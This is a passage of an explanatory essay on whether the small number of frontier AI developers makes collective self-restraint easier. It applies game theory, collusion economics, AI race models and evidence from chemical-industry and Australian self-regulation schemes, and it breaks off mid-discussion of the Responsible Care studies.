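# Market concentration among frontier AI developers as a condition for self-regulation

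## What self-regulation and market concentration mean

A small group of companies builds the most capable AI models. Those models may also be the most dangerous, so people inside and outside the industry have asked whether the companies could jointly restrain themselves, for example by agreeing to delay a risky release or slow the growth of capabilities, and then keeping to the agreement. Many writers on regulation hold that an industry regulates itself best when a few large firms dominate it. If they are right, the small number of AI developers is an advantage for self-regulation, even though a competition authority would see it as a problem.

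### Rules that an industry sets for itself

Industry self-regulation means rules that firms jointly set and enforce on themselves, beyond what the law requires. This definition follows *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), which draws mainly on the chemical industry. Lenox defines self-regulation as providing public goods beyond what the law requires, where a public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not contribute to it. A single firm can do this, but industry self-regulation takes collective action, usually through a trade association. Lenox's main example is Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that the American chemical makers' association launched in 1989, when public opinion had turned against the industry.

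Some joint rules, such as sharing methods for testing models, require companies to give up almost nothing. Collective restraint is more demanding because several developers agree to limit or delay something that each could profitably do alone, such as selling a finished model. The argument about the number of firms matters most for such restraint, because each party has a continuing incentive to break the agreement.

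A company's own safety policy is different from a joint arrangement between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how they will handle extreme risks from their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and told a television interviewer that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development. OpenAI can start or stop doing this without anyone's consent, and its rivals have no obligation to do anything in return. Usage of the term "self-regulation" varies, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies it to individual safety policies, voluntary commitments and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Only the joint arrangements are relevant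 to whether a few firms agree more easily than many.

A code that a government writes is not self-regulation either, even if the government calls it voluntary. The White House finished such a framework for frontier models in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration set the terms. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework works as a licensing regime in which the president controls when companies may release new models. If that is correct, the companies' compliance is evidence of the government's power over them, but very little evidence about whether they could restrain one another.

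Self-regulation backed by law is the hardest kind to distinguish from government regulation. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to belong, so a broker that is expelled or resigns loses that business. By July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator for AI, with industry input, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body modeled on FINRA, but without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would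 therefore lack the legal obligation that keeps brokers in FINRA. Even for bodies with that legal backing, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework of Regulation* (Steele, 2026) supports only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

### The free-rider problem

A firm may accept costs that the law does not impose because firms suffer for one another's failures. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so they punish both. After the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. New laws, boycotts and lawsuits can also reach firms that were not involved. A disaster involving one AI developer's model could plausibly bring strict regulation and public anger on all developers, so each gains when the others are careful. Altruism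 is a weaker explanation. Lenox doubts that it explains much, since shareholders and cheaper rivals tend to remove altruistic managers.

A free rider is a firm that benefits from its rivals' restraint without showing any itself. The incentive to free ride can be strong. Suppose four developers have each finished a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Delaying release by three months for extra safety work would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales. Each developer's delay would make a disaster less likely, saving each of the four an expected $40 million in future fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

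One developer's result then depends on what the other three do:

| Other developers that delay | Its result if it delays | Its result if it releases now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$60 million | $0 |
| 1 | −$20 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $80 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $120 million |

Each developer gains $60 million if all four delay and nothing if none does. Yet in every row, a developer does $60 million better by releasing now, because its own delay costs it $100 million and returns only $40 million to it. The other $120 million of benefit goes to its competitors. If the managers of all four developers reason this way, all four will release and be worse off than if they had waited.

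An agreement could solve this if breaking it carried a penalty of more than $60 million. But industries have trouble imposing penalties. As Lenox points out, American antitrust law does not let firms jointly boycott a competitor or raise its prices, and fines imposed by an association are likely to worry antitrust regulators too. A firm has to accept any remaining punishment voluntarily, and it can escape by leaving the scheme. It can also stay in and quietly do less than it promised. Lenox calls such members "laggards" and reserves "free riders" for firms that stay outside, but both get a benefit that others pay for.

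The table covers only the developers. The $40 million figures are savings to companies, while most of the damage from an attack on computer systems would fall on other people. Schuett and colleagues write that some of the costs frontier AI imposes on third parties could exceed what a developer can pay in compensation. So even an agreement that every member kept would tend to settle on the amount of caution that suits the industry, and the public might want much more.

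### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or close to the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" excludes systems built for one task, such as reading X-rays. The frontier moves as models improve, so a company that stops improving its own drops out of the group within a year or two. There is no agreed threshold for how close to the frontier a company must be, and the number of frontier developers depends on where that threshold is set.

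The definition refers to companies because they are the ones that would make an agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend that legislators also focus on companies, because the technical features of dangerous models keep changing. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest looking instead at a developer's annual spending on AI research or computing power. In mid-2025 they put the number of American companies producing frontier systems at five to ten.

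As of December 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In September, all five and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft, best known in this field as an investor in OpenAI, also trains its own models. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) names it, along with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies with government testing agreements. In China, the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Several of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

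### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or of a key resource, which for AI might be advanced chips. Economists have two common measures of it, both based on each firm's percentage share.

The four-firm ratio is the simpler measure. It is the sum of the market shares of the four largest firms. In a market where four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the ratio is 100 percent. It would also be 100 percent if one company dominated the market with 97 percent and three others held 1 percent each.

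The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) picks up that difference by squaring each share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ to sₙ are the percentage shares of all n firms. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which makes the figures easier to picture.

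| Shares (percent) | Four-firm ratio | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 100 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| Four firms with 25 each | 100 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Five firms with 20 each | 80 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Six firms with 16.67 each | 67 | 1,667 | 6 |

American competition authorities regard a market as highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. On the scale above, that threshold falls between five and six equal firms. The threshold comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, part of the guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued jointly in 2023. The authorities first set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

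The authorities use the index to judge mergers. When two firms with shares of a and b percent combine, the HHI rises by 2ab. A merger of the two smallest firms in the worked example would raise it by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, to 3,400. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger adding more than 100 points harms competition, although the companies can try to rebut the presumption. One reason for the presumption is that the remaining firms may find it easier to coordinate. Writers who expect concentrated industries to regulate themselves well are relying on much the same effect, but they hope the firms will coordinate on safety and not on prices.

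Calculating an HHI requires deciding which products compete with each other and whether to measure market shares by revenue, users or computing power. For AI, those choices could produce quite different scores. The U.S. Department of Justice says the authorities may instead count the significant competitors where shares are hard to measure or where a wide gap separates those competitors from the rest.

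### The argument in four premises

People who work with self-regulatory schemes have long suggested that it helps to have few firms in a market. The Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances* presents several versions of this idea collected by a government taskforce. The Australian Consumers' Association told the taskforce that self-regulation works well with a small number of large players, as in banking or insurance, in contrast to a large number of small ones, as in financial planning. The federal industry department also favoured markets with few participants, provided that a large and well-organised association backed the scheme, citing costs, broad participation and enforcement. The taskforce's own consultant disagreed, and the taskforce itself favoured competitive markets.

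Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. An industry with few firms can reach and enforce an agreement more easily than an industry with many.
2. Frontier AI has few firms.
3. It will continue to have few firms for as long as the restraint needs to last.
4. Those few firms are the ones that matter. Nobody outside the group can build a model that reaches the hazard threshold, the capability level at which a model could cause the harm that the agreement should prevent.

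Therefore frontier developers are better placed than most industries to restrain themselves jointly.

The conclusion is that frontier AI developers are better placed than most industries to regulate themselves. It leaves open whether they will agree to do so, and whether this advantage is enough when the possible harm is very large.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. The first is a general claim about industries, so the history of chemicals, finance and other industries is evidence about it. The second depends on how the market is defined, and the third is a forecast. The fourth concerns what models can do and who can build them, which market shares do not measure. Suppose five companies held 99 percent of AI revenue and kept their agreement, while a sixth, with the remaining 1 percent, trained a model past the hazard threshold. The sixth company would add only one point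 to the HHI, but the agreement would have failed at its purpose.

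## Why a small number of firms should make restraint easier

Several separate mechanisms could make restraint easier for a few firms than for many. Each works only under certain conditions. Economists developed most of the theory for price-fixing and pollution, where firms are not racing to finish first.

### The largest firm's share of the benefit

The economist Mancur Olson argued in a 1965 book that free riding often keeps groups from pursuing a common interest. Small groups are the main exception. Suppose that a $100 million safety programme would save an industry $1 billion in losses. A firm that would bear 30 percent of those losses gains $300 million from the programme, so it benefits even if it pays the full cost. A firm that would bear 2 percent gains only $20 million, so it does not pay.

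A firm therefore acts alone when

share of the benefit × total benefit > cost.

With n equal firms, each firm's share is 1/n. The programme in the example returns ten times its cost, so a firm would pay for it alone if the industry had nine equal firms or fewer. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) compares a group of ten, whose members each get a tenth of the benefit of acting, with a group of a million, whose members each get a millionth.

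The smaller firms have no reason to pay for more safety once the largest has paid for as much as it wants. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The industry also tends to get too little safety. A firm with a 30 percent share stops spending when an extra dollar would prevent less than about $3.33 of losses to the industry, because it would save less than a dollar itself.

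Having few firms is not enough if the benefit of delay is only slightly larger than the cost. In the earlier example with four developers, delaying a model cost a developer $100 million and saved all four a total of $160 million. If there were only two developers and they shared that saving equally, each would get $80 million, less than the cost of delaying, so both would still release. A developer would delay on its own only if it received more than 62.5 percent of the saving.

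A large developer could pay by itself for research that makes everyone's models safer, but it often cannot supply the benefit of a delay alone. If it holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one a week later, the delay may have prevented no harm. Olson's argument is thus a better explanation of why a large developer might fund shared safety research than of why it might hold back a product.

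Olson also describes how groups can act together when they are too large for any member's share of the benefit to make contributing worthwhile. They can use "selective incentives", which reward or punish members according to whether they contributed. FINRA membership works this way, because a broker that leaves loses its business with the public.

### Bargaining and monitoring

Four firms form six pairs and twenty form 190, so an agreement that every firm must discuss with every other quickly becomes laborious as the number of firms grows. Olson gives a more basic reason why small numbers help. In an industry with two large firms, each one's decisions visibly affect the other's profits, so each can make its cooperation depend on the other's, and both have a reason to keep bargaining until they reach the best joint result. In a very large group, no member's decision noticeably changes what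 anyone else should do, so there is nothing to bargain over. Even small groups need time to bargain, and Olson predicts only that they will reach the best joint result eventually.

Competition authorities worry about the same ability to coordinate. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, examine how firms can keep prices high without discussing them. They accept that larger groups find it harder to agree on terms, but note that little economic research supports this intuition.

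Firms then have to check that everyone is keeping to the terms. In a stable market, a firm can detect a rival's secret price cut from the fall in its own sales. If demand sometimes collapses for other reasons, the firm cannot tell whether a rival has cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues present a model in which two firms have to answer every sudden loss of sales with a temporary price war, even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise a firm that cheated could always blame weak demand. In this model, the firms cannot sustain high prices if demand collapses more than half the time.

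AI developers would find some promises easy to monitor and others hard. Everyone can see a public release, but rivals, however few there are, may not be able to tell when a developer shortens its safety tests or trains a stronger model for internal use. The terms of a promise could also be vague. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would break an unspoken understanding about prices, and AI developers could similarly disagree about whether a trial with selected customers counts as a release.

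### Shared reputation

When outsiders judge firms as a group, the firms share a reputation. Lenox, drawing on work with Andrew King and Michael Barnett, calls this a "reputation commons". As with a shared pasture, any firm can damage the industry's good name, and all of them benefit from its upkeep.

If customers and activists could judge each firm accurately, careful firms would win business from careless ones and would not need a joint scheme. But Lenox doubts that a careful firm can easily prove its record by publishing its own figures. Outsiders would have no comparable figures from its competitors, and activists may even target the one firm whose record they can inspect. Activists may also target a firm because it is large and visible, which gives the biggest firms an extra reason to care about the industry's reputation.

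In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sees the same problem in frontier AI and compares the possible damage with that from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

It is less clear that a small number of firms strengthens this mechanism. Each firm in a small industry has a larger stake in the common reputation, as Olson's argument suggests, but outsiders can tell four firms apart more easily than forty. Many people know which company makes the chatbot they use, and after an accident they might switch to a competitor, which would then gain from the accident. Developers probably share the risk of a harsh new law more fully than the risk of losing customers, because a law would apply to all of them.

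### Punishment in repeated dealings

Even where antitrust law rules out fines and boycotts, firms that deal with one another repeatedly can still penalize each other by ending their cooperation.

Ivaldi and colleagues work out when this is enough. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and keep the price high. Together they earn a profit of π in each period, so each earns π/n. Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. At an interest rate of 10 percent, δ is 1/1.10, or about 0.91. A firm that keeps to the arrangement forever earns

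π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)].

A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Each firm therefore cooperates if

π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of equal firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement | Highest interest rate per period |
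|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% |

Each additional firm makes cooperation harder to sustain. Every firm's share of the joint profit shrinks, so it has less to lose if cooperation ends, and it can gain more at the others' expense by cheating.

The "period" in the formula is the time rivals need to notice a violation and respond, and a long one can undo the advantage of having few firms. At 10 percent annual interest, firms have an annual discount factor of 0.909. Six firms need a factor of at least 0.83 to sustain an agreement if they notice a violation and respond within a year, so the agreement holds. If they take two years, the required annual factor rises to 0.913 and the agreement fails, though three firms could still sustain one.

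Uneven market shares also make cooperation harder. A firm with a fraction s of the profits cooperates only if its discount factor, δ, is at least 1 − s, so the smallest firm sets the requirement. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, δ must be at least 0.90, the same as for ten equal firms. Four firms with 25 percent each need only 0.75, even though their market has a lower HHI (2,500 against 3,000). Olson's mechanism works best when one firm is much larger than the rest, whereas this one works best among equals, so a single measure of concentration cannot predict both. Ivaldi and colleagues add that unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, which also make cooperation harder. For example, a firm with much lower costs has less to fear from a price war.

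The prospect of new competitors also weakens the punishment, because firms have less to lose from a price war if an entrant is likely to drive prices down anyway. In a version with two established firms, Ivaldi and colleagues find that a 50 percent chance of temporary entry in each period raises the required discount factor from 0.50 to 0.67, as much as adding a permanent third firm would.

The formula is about prices, however, and restraint on safety may work differently. The number of firms matters so much in the table because a firm that cheats takes all of its rivals' profits. Suppose instead that the four AI developers decide again whether to delay with each new generation of models. Each earns $60 million per generation while all four wait. A developer that stops waiting earns $120 million once and nothing afterwards. Each developer will then keep waiting if δ is at least 0.50, compared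 with the 0.75 that the price formula gives for four firms.

More firms would still make that agreement harder to sustain, but only modestly. If each delay still costs $100 million and saves the industry $160 million, shared equally among the firms, the required discount factor is 0.25 for two firms and 0.55 for six, and it never exceeds 0.625 however many firms there are. Whether restraint is much harder for six developers than for three therefore depends on how much business a developer can take from its rivals by moving first.

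Punishing a firm that breaks an agreement also does more harm when the agreement is about safety. The collapse of a price agreement gives customers lower prices, but when a safety agreement collapses, the careful firms punish the cheat by becoming less careful, which exposes them and the public to the danger they were trying to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the general point that once part of a group is contributing, it cannot punish the rest by withdrawing without harming itself. Rivals may therefore doubt that the careful firms would carry out the threat. Even where the condition holds, it shows only that firms could sustain an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that the theory does not predict whether firms will reach one, or which one they will reach.

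### Pre-empting legislation

An industry may restrain itself to avoid stricter limits from a legislature. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a three-stage game about pollution. First, firms decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law. If they do, firms lobby against them, and the government sets a requirement that reflects pressure from both sides. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

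Lobbying takes time and money, so consumers will settle for somewhat less voluntary clean-up than a law would bring. Firms can offer just enough to keep them out of politics, but they do this only when organising is neither too hard nor too easy for consumers. If it is very hard, no law is coming and the firms do nothing. If it is very easy, consumers may demand so much that the firms prefer to fight.

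The firms also face a free-rider problem, because each would like the others to do the cleaning up. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting separately can still prevent a law, as long as each knows that its contribution decides the outcome. Firms that coordinate can do so under a wider range of conditions. Both findings seem to favour small industries, where one firm's refusal is more likely to be decisive and a joint plan is easier to arrange.

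Maxwell and colleagues are more cautious about the effect of the number of firms. They agree that free riding gets worse as firms multiply. But the amount of restraint needed to satisfy the public depends on how hard each side would lobby, so it could rise or fall with the number of firms. They also cite evidence that voluntary clean-up was more common in unconcentrated industries. One possible reason is that a few rich firms able to organise a voluntary code could also organise a campaign to defeat legislation.

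Their model assumes that the firms' voluntary clean-up is binding, for example because they have built it into their factories. That assumption fits AI badly, because a developer that promised to delay risky releases could go back on the promise soon after the bill failed.

### A model of a race to build AI

So far, the firms have been in business indefinitely, with no finish line. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider a contest that ends when one team builds a transformative AI. It works as follows:

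1. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

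A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping all precautions. That point rarely matters when μ is large, and the most capable team usually wins, but it can easily decide the race when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

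s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of competing teams rises. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so the extra danger from its own carelessness seems small to it, while the advantage of improving its position stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap between the two strongest teams, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to take enough risk to overtake the leader.

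With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Having fewer teams is safer throughout this table, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But having more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

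The number of teams can matter less than other features of the race. If μ is 0.5, so that cutting corners counts for more than skill, a race between two teams at full enmity has a 75 to 83 percent chance of disaster, depending on what the teams know. With six teams and a μ of 6, the chance is between 0 and 38 percent. The size of the leader's lead can also matter more than the number of teams. When capabilities are public and enmity is full, the chance of disaster is 90 percent for two teams separated by 0.1, but 20 percent for six teams whose leader is 0.8 ahead.

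In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are always safest when nobody knows any team's capabilities, whereas firms in repeated dealings need to observe one another to enforce an agreement. The two results concern different information. A firm may be willing to take precautions if it knows that a competitor is taking them, but it has a reason to hurry if it knows that a competitor is just behind. Sharing only the first kind of information could be hard in practice, because inspecting a developer's safety tests is likely to reveal how capable its models are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement requires.

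Their model leaves out much that would matter for an actual agreement. The teams choose once and do not negotiate, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The model shows how strong the temptation to cut corners could be before anyone tries to agree on restraint.

### What makes cooperation worthwhile

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask what could reduce that temptation. They consider two companies that each either cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. For one company, let a be the value of mutual cooperation and b the value of cooperating while the other defects. Let c be the value of defecting while the other cooperates, and d the value of mutual defection. If the company thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

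pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each term corresponds to one of five factors that favour cooperation. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other (p is high), when both gain a lot from cooperating (a is high) and when being let down does them little harm (b is not too low). It also helps if taking advantage of the other brings little reward (c is low) and if mutual defection is bad for both (d is low).

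In the delay example with two developers, each gains $60 million if both wait. A developer that waits alone loses $20 million, one that releases alone gains $80 million, and neither gains anything if both release. Releasing is better whatever the other does, so even a developer that fully trusts its rival to wait does better by releasing. If customers dislike a developer that rushes while its rival waits, and this cuts the $80 million to $50 million, waiting becomes worthwhile for a developer that puts the chance of its rival waiting above two-thirds.

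The number of companies is not one of the five factors, and Askell and colleagues leave its effect to future research. It could still matter by changing how confident a developer can be that all its rivals will cooperate. If a developer thinks each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, and one defection would spoil the agreement, the developer can be 90 percent sure it will hold with one rival but only 59 percent sure with five. With the same payoffs as before, 59 percent would be too low to make restraint worthwhile.

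The leading companies in a small field may also be closely matched, and Askell and colleagues argue that this makes cooperation harder. When two companies are nearly level, a small cut in safety could put either of them ahead, so each has more to gain from defecting and more reason to expect the other to defect. They point out that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which have made unsafe products costly for the companies. That explanation does not depend on the number of drug companies.

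### Two racers compared with six ordinary competitors

A race can cancel the advantage of having few firms because it may end before anyone can punish a firm that cheats. Ivaldi and colleagues study two firms that face a probability ρ (rho) in each period that one of them makes a breakthrough and drives the other out of the market. Future cooperation is worth less because it may never happen, so the firms behave as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ instead of δ. With a discount factor of 0.90, six firms in an ordinary market can sustain an agreement, since they need only 0.83. Two firms need only 0.50, but if the chance of a decisive breakthrough is 50 percent in each period, their effective discount factor is 0.45, which is too low to sustain an agreement.

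Suppose that each of six ordinary firms earns $1 billion a year while an agreement lasts. At a discount factor of 0.90, those earnings are worth $10 billion to each firm today. A firm that broke the agreement would earn $6 billion in one year and nothing afterwards, so all six keep to it. This calculation understates the temptation to cheat in an AI race, where cheating would probably affect which firm makes the breakthrough.

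Now suppose that two AI developers also earn $1 billion a year each from an agreement, but the first to reach some capability will win a prize worth $100 billion. If breaking the agreement raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it gains $20 billion on average, twice the value of everything it could lose when cooperation ends. Once one developer has won, the other may have no way to retaliate.

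This result depends on the prize being large and lasting, and Askell and colleagues note that it might not be. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. AI development could also be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead but nobody wins for good. The threat of ending cooperation would then regain much of its deterrent effect, although companies that were nearly level would still be tempted to hurry.

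## What studies of real industries show

The evidence from real industries is as divided as the theory. At an Australian inquiry, experienced people argued both for and against having few firms. Research on American chemical companies suggests that enforcement may matter more than the number of firms.

### The Australian taskforce

In 1999 and 2000 the Australian government's taskforce on self-regulation asked businesses, regulators and consumer groups where self-regulation works best. It also commissioned the consultancy Tasman Asia Pacific to write *Analysis of market circumstances*, a study of codes in industries such as advertising, supermarkets, insurance and prescription medicines.

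The taskforce, whose findings the Australian Treasury published, concluded that self-regulation is less effective where an industry consists of many smaller businesses that do not communicate with each other. One reason is that a scheme may not cover enough of the industry. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, said a scheme can more easily cover an industry with fewer and larger organisations, because small firms and individual practitioners often stay outside. The association of pension funds thought a scheme needed nearly every firm in the industry to join. Motor traders complained that businesses that broke the codes for franchising and petrol retailing could drop out and carry on as before.

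Yet the taskforce also concluded that self-regulation works better in competitive markets, because a firm that can lose customers to a rival has a reason to follow a code and to advertise that it does. NRMA, an insurer and motoring organisation, made this argument about its own markets.

Tasman Asia Pacific expected self-regulation to work better with relatively many competing firms that sell similar products. Such firms save money by sharing the cost of a scheme. Because their products are similar, one firm's misconduct is also more likely to damage the others' sales, which gives them a reason to stop it. The consultants thought that where economies of scale leave very few firms, those firms are more likely to use joint rules to reduce competition among themselves. The Australian Consumers' Association, by contrast, preferred a few large players.

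These views conflict less than they seem to, because the number of firms is a proxy for both cohesion and competition. Firms are cohesive when they talk to each other, want similar things and have an association able to run a scheme. They compete when customers can easily leave one firm for another. Insurance shows why cohesion and competition need to be separated from the number of firms. Both the consumers' association and NRMA thought self-regulation worked there, but the consumers' association cited it as an industry with a small number of large players, while NRMA described intense competition between a significant number of participants.

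Separating the three features gives four main cases:

| Market | Few firms? | Cohesive? | Competitive? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large insurers with an active association | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firms can agree and have a reason to comply |
| Many makers of similar products with a strong association | No | Yes | Yes | Self-regulation can work if most firms join |
| Many small businesses with little contact | No | No | Yes | Many firms stay outside, and enforcement is weak |
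| Very few firms, protected by economies of scale | Yes | Yes | No | Firms can agree, but perhaps on competing less |

Having few firms therefore makes an agreement easier to reach but does not ensure that the public benefits. ASIC expected wider coverage in an industry with fewer firms, but thought competition reduced the risk of a scheme becoming anti-competitive. The taskforce saw a milder version of the problem in telecommunications, where companies were writing codes about their own commercial dealings much faster than codes to protect consumers.

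Cohesion depends on more than the number of firms. Tasman Asia Pacific expected firms to find common interests more easily if they used similar technology to make similar products. It described prescription medicine makers as having a strong association that covered most of the market, even though they competed hard for doctors' attention. Their scientists could also judge whether a competitor's claims about a drug were misleading, so the firms could police one another.

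Most of this evidence is opinion, much of it from organisations with an interest in the answer. The taskforce did not measure how performance varied with the number of firms. It concluded that governments should judge each industry separately, since a well-designed scheme could sometimes overcome an unfavourable market.

Some of the inquiry's other findings count against self-regulation in frontier AI, even if there are very few developers. The taskforce thought self-regulation worked best where problems were clearly defined and there was no high risk of serious or widespread harm. It also thought mature industries might do better because their rogue traders had already gone. The consultants expected the worst results for highly complex products whose harmful effects neither makers nor buyers understood well. Frontier AI is a young industry with complex products, and collective restraint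 would be meant to prevent severe harm.

### Market power and pollution

Economic theory offers a reason to disagree with the Australian consultants. *Self-Regulation of Pollution* (Garvie 1997), a study for the Italian research institute Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), uses a mathematical model, with no data from actual industries, to examine when firms will clean up voluntarily.

In the model, consumers dislike pollution and buy less of a product the more they know about the emissions from making it. Several identical firms each decide how much to produce and how much to spend on controlling emissions. When one firm installs cleaner equipment, demand for the product rises, and the firm is rewarded with a higher price.

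The reward for cleaning up depends on market power, the ability to influence the market price. Suppose one firm's new equipment costs $20 million and raises the price by $1 a tonne. A firm that sells 40 million tonnes would earn an extra $40 million, so it buys the equipment, while a firm that sells 5 million tonnes would earn only an extra $5 million and does not. In a market with so many firms that none can affect the price, no firm has this reason to clean up.

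Even large firms do too little pollution control on their own, because their competitors also benefit from the higher price. An industry code can correct this. In Garvie's version, an association chooses the level of pollution control that maximises the industry's profit, and the firms then decide separately how much to produce. This leads to more pollution control and more output than when each firm writes its own code.

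Voluntary schemes fall further short of the ideal outcome as an industry becomes more competitive, and come closer to it as the pollutant becomes more toxic. Garvie concludes that they work best in highly concentrated industries whose pollutants build up in the environment, and are unsuitable for highly competitive industries whose pollutants do not.

The model's conclusion differs from that of the consultants, Tasman Asia Pacific, largely because the model assumes that the association controls only pollution. The firms therefore cannot use it to cut production and raise prices, which the consultants feared they would do. The model's conclusion also depends on buyers who know about the harm and will pay more to avoid it. People who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack but do not buy AI models would have no such influence on the price.

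### Responsible Care

Researchers have studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data on thousands of plants. The trade association required its members to adopt the programme's code, which contained more than 100 management practices but set few targets. For example, the code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for failing to comply. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

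In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether a self-regulation programme such as Responsible Care could work. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members owned about a third of the plants.

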